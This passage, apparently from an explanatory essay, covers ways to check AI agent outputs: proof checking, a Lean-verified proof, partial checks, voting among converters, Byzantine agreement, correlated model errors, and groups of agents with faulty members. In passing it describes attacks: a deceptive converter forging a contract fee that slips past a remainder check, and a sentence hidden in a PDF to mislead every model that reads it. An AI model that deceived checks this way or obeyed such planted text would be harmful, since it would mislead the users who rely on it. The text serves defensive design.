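Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the check requires neither cryptography nor an outside party. An attacker who stole a supplier's password would gain little, because a malicious update would still need a valid proof.

For the mail agent, the policy could be the assumption behind P1, that the converter opens no network connections and never writes to the approval log. The supplier would do the hard work of finding a proof, and the user's computer would only have to check it.

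The proof covers only what the policy specifies, so a policy about network connections alone wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp from secretly copying emails. The proof also covers only code, not a skill's written instructions.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines in the language Lean. Nobody could have read it in a day, but the next day Lean's users certified it as correct. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they had established four things:

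- **The statement is right.** Experts had already vetted the formal version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
- **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported file.

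None of these points depends on trusting Alpöge or the AI. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an extra assumption.

Checkers can have faults too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a spike in bugs found in Lean's own checker and others in 2026, when AI models had become very good at finding them. Users therefore run several checkers, hoping that no two share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement, provided that set theory is consistent.

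Compiling a stranger's proof is risky too, because the source files could contain malicious code. The checkers avoided this risk by checking the exported file instead, which can't run code.

Checking the statement still requires human judgment. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it accidentally allows zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean would accept this as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it. A formal statement can also be true but different from the one readers expect. When OpenAI published 290 mathematical results with Lean code, the code for about 38 of them didn't state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did).

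### Which agent outputs have a check

Few of an agent's outputs are as easy to check as a factorisation.

| Output | Check that ordinary code can make | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors of a number | multiply them | nothing |
| Total of a column | add the original figures again | nothing |
| Quotation from a file | search the file for the exact words | nearby words that change the meaning |
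| Repair to a program | run the program's tests | behaviour that no test covers |
| Text of a PDF | compare it with any text stored in the file | scanned pages, the layout of tables |
| Summary | look up its names and figures in the source | omissions, facts combined wrongly |

P4 has no robust form when the system relies entirely on the converter, and only partial checks are available. Many PDFs contain text that a small trusted program can extract, so the loop could compare the amounts in that text with the converter's. A scanned contract contains only images of words, which the small program can't read, so the user needs the converter to read them.

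Partial checks are much better at catching accidents than deliberate deception. One old check on multiplication compares remainders after division by nine. It catches about eight out of nine random errors, but a program designed to deceive can always produce an error that passes. The altered fee would pass, because \$50,000 and \$5,000 both leave a remainder of 5.

Another partial check looks for contradictions. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give models pairs of claims, exactly one of which is true. For the contract, a pair could be "the fee is above \$10,000" and "the fee is \$10,000 or less". A model that accepts both must be wrong, even if nobody knows the fee. In their illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The check catches those 6 shared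 errors but misses the other 4, where both models are consistently wrong.

### Comparing several converters

An operator who lacks a good check could install several converters and have the loop compare their results. If the loop receives each result directly, $2f+1$ converters are enough to outvote $f$ bad ones, as long as the good ones agree. Even good converters will probably produce different spacing and line breaks, so the loop might compare only the amounts and dates.

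Two converters can't outvote each other, but if they disagree, at least one is wrong. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention two systems that worked this way. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps, and the system disconnected if their results differed too much for too long. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed.

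The mail agent could similarly hold an email and ask the user. One malicious converter could then delay every contract, but it couldn't get a false fee past an honest converter. Each extra converter also reads the private contract, so each needs its own isolation.

### Agreement when nobody trusted counts the votes

Agreement is harder to reach when the participants have to exchange messages and no trusted program collects the votes. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), describe a commander who sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants. Some of the generals may be traitors who say anything they like. A solution has to meet two conditions:

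- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the commander's order.

Three generals can't manage this if one may be a traitor. Consider what Lieutenant 1 hears in two situations:

| | Lieutenant 2 is the traitor | The commander is the traitor |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's order to Lieutenant 1 | attack | attack |
| Commander's order to Lieutenant 2 | attack | retreat |
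| Lieutenant 2 reports the order as | retreat (a lie) | retreat (the truth) |

Lieutenant 1 gets the same messages whether the traitor is Lieutenant 2 or the commander. When Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because the loyal commander ordered it. Lieutenant 1 must therefore also attack when the commander is the traitor. In that case, by the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the commander's order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

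A commander and three lieutenants can still coordinate if one of the four is a traitor. The lieutenants tell each other which order they received, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still gets the correct order from the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, which is a majority. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three orders and make the same choice.

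In general, agreement despite $f$ traitors requires at least $3f+1$ generals. To see why six can't cope with two traitors, suppose they could. Three generals could then each play two of the six roles, and one traitor among the three would control only two roles. The three could therefore agree despite one traitor, which is impossible.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit. If the commander signs both "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants can show each other the two orders and see that the commander is a traitor. Lamport and colleagues prove that, with signatures, a solution exists for any number of generals and traitors.

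Agreeing on a value doesn't make it correct. Lamport and colleagues note that if an input device is faulty, their method guarantees only that every processor uses the same input. Similarly, if a single converter wrongly changes the fee in a contract to \$5,000, ten honest agents who read the converted contract can all agree on that incorrect fee.

Agents built on language models also fit the theory poorly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that these agents' outputs vary at random, so two honest agents may give different answers. The number of bad agents can also grow during a run, whereas the theory requires a fixed limit, $f$.

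### Why separate components fail together

Majority voting improves reliability most when components fail independently. If each of three components gets a yes-or-no question wrong with probability $p$, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

For $p = 1\%$, this is about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,400. If all three always fail on the same questions, it stays at 1%.

Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals show a threat. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another, then ran every version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of the tests.

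At least two programs failed in the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, this would have happened only about 126 times. In two tests, eight programs failed. Some of the students had made the same subtle mistakes. For example, more than one program tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees but not 180.

Knight and Leveson caution that they studied only one application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. They conclude that voting may improve reliability less than it would if the programs failed independently, not that voting is useless.

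Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

A vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting doesn't show which one.

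If every model is wrong, no vote among their answers can be right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). An estimate based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted that this would happen on only about 2% of problems, so testing models in pairs can make a large group look safer than it is.

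Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, estimated how strongly errors depend on each other, using a correlation $\rho$ that is 0 for independent errors and 1 for complete dependence. Asking the same model again usually gave a value close to 1. Openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6. In an idealised committee whose members are each right with probability $p$, where $p$ is above one half, adding more members brings the error of a majority vote towards

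$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $p = 80\%$ and $\rho = 0.6$, this is about 14%. A single member is wrong 20% of the time, so even an unlimited number of votes would remove less than a third of the errors.

Choosing models from different families may help very little. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read 15 models' judgments from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, two models from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for two from the same family. With another type, the rates were 8.9% for different families and 8.4% for the same family. Selecting models by measured diversity works somewhat better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected this way gave fewer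 wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, by at most 4.3 per 100 questions.

All these figures describe accidental errors. An attacker can make components fail together, for example by hiding a sentence in a PDF that misleads every model that reads it. Three converters that depend on the same compromised library provide no more protection than one.

### Groups of agents with faulty members

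The damage a faulty agent does depends partly on how the group is organised. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) tested six systems on four kinds of task by introducing mistakes into agents' responses. Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical layout, where one agent directs two others that also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two layouts. Adding an agent to review messages and letting agents challenge each other's results helped the systems recover from up to 96.4% of the errors.

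The best layout also depends on the task. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested groups with malicious members in several layouts. Depending on the layout, accuracy ranged from 69% to 87% on school maths problems and from 34% to 94% on XSTest, a test of judgments about which requests are safe. An operator who tested a layout only on maths could badly misjudge its performance on safety questions.

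*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studied faulty messages rather than faulty agents, and found that a flat layout was more resilient than a hierarchical one. The flat layout gave information an additional route through the group. This helped most when the fault affected the handover of evidence and the other route still carried the evidence. If the fault came before the evidence reached that route, the layout made little difference.

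Larger groups of agents can survive failures better but have more trouble agreeing. *ResMAS* (2026) found that groups with more agents and more connections coped better when agents failed at random. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups could agree on a number when no agent preferred a particular one. Even without malicious members, the groups often failed, and larger groups did worse. A few malicious members reduced success further.

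Most of these failures were delays and deadlocks, and the groups seldom agreed on a corrupted number. If the mail agent relied on such a group, P3 would probably fail more often than P4. The loop's timer could then stop the discussion and send the user a failure report.
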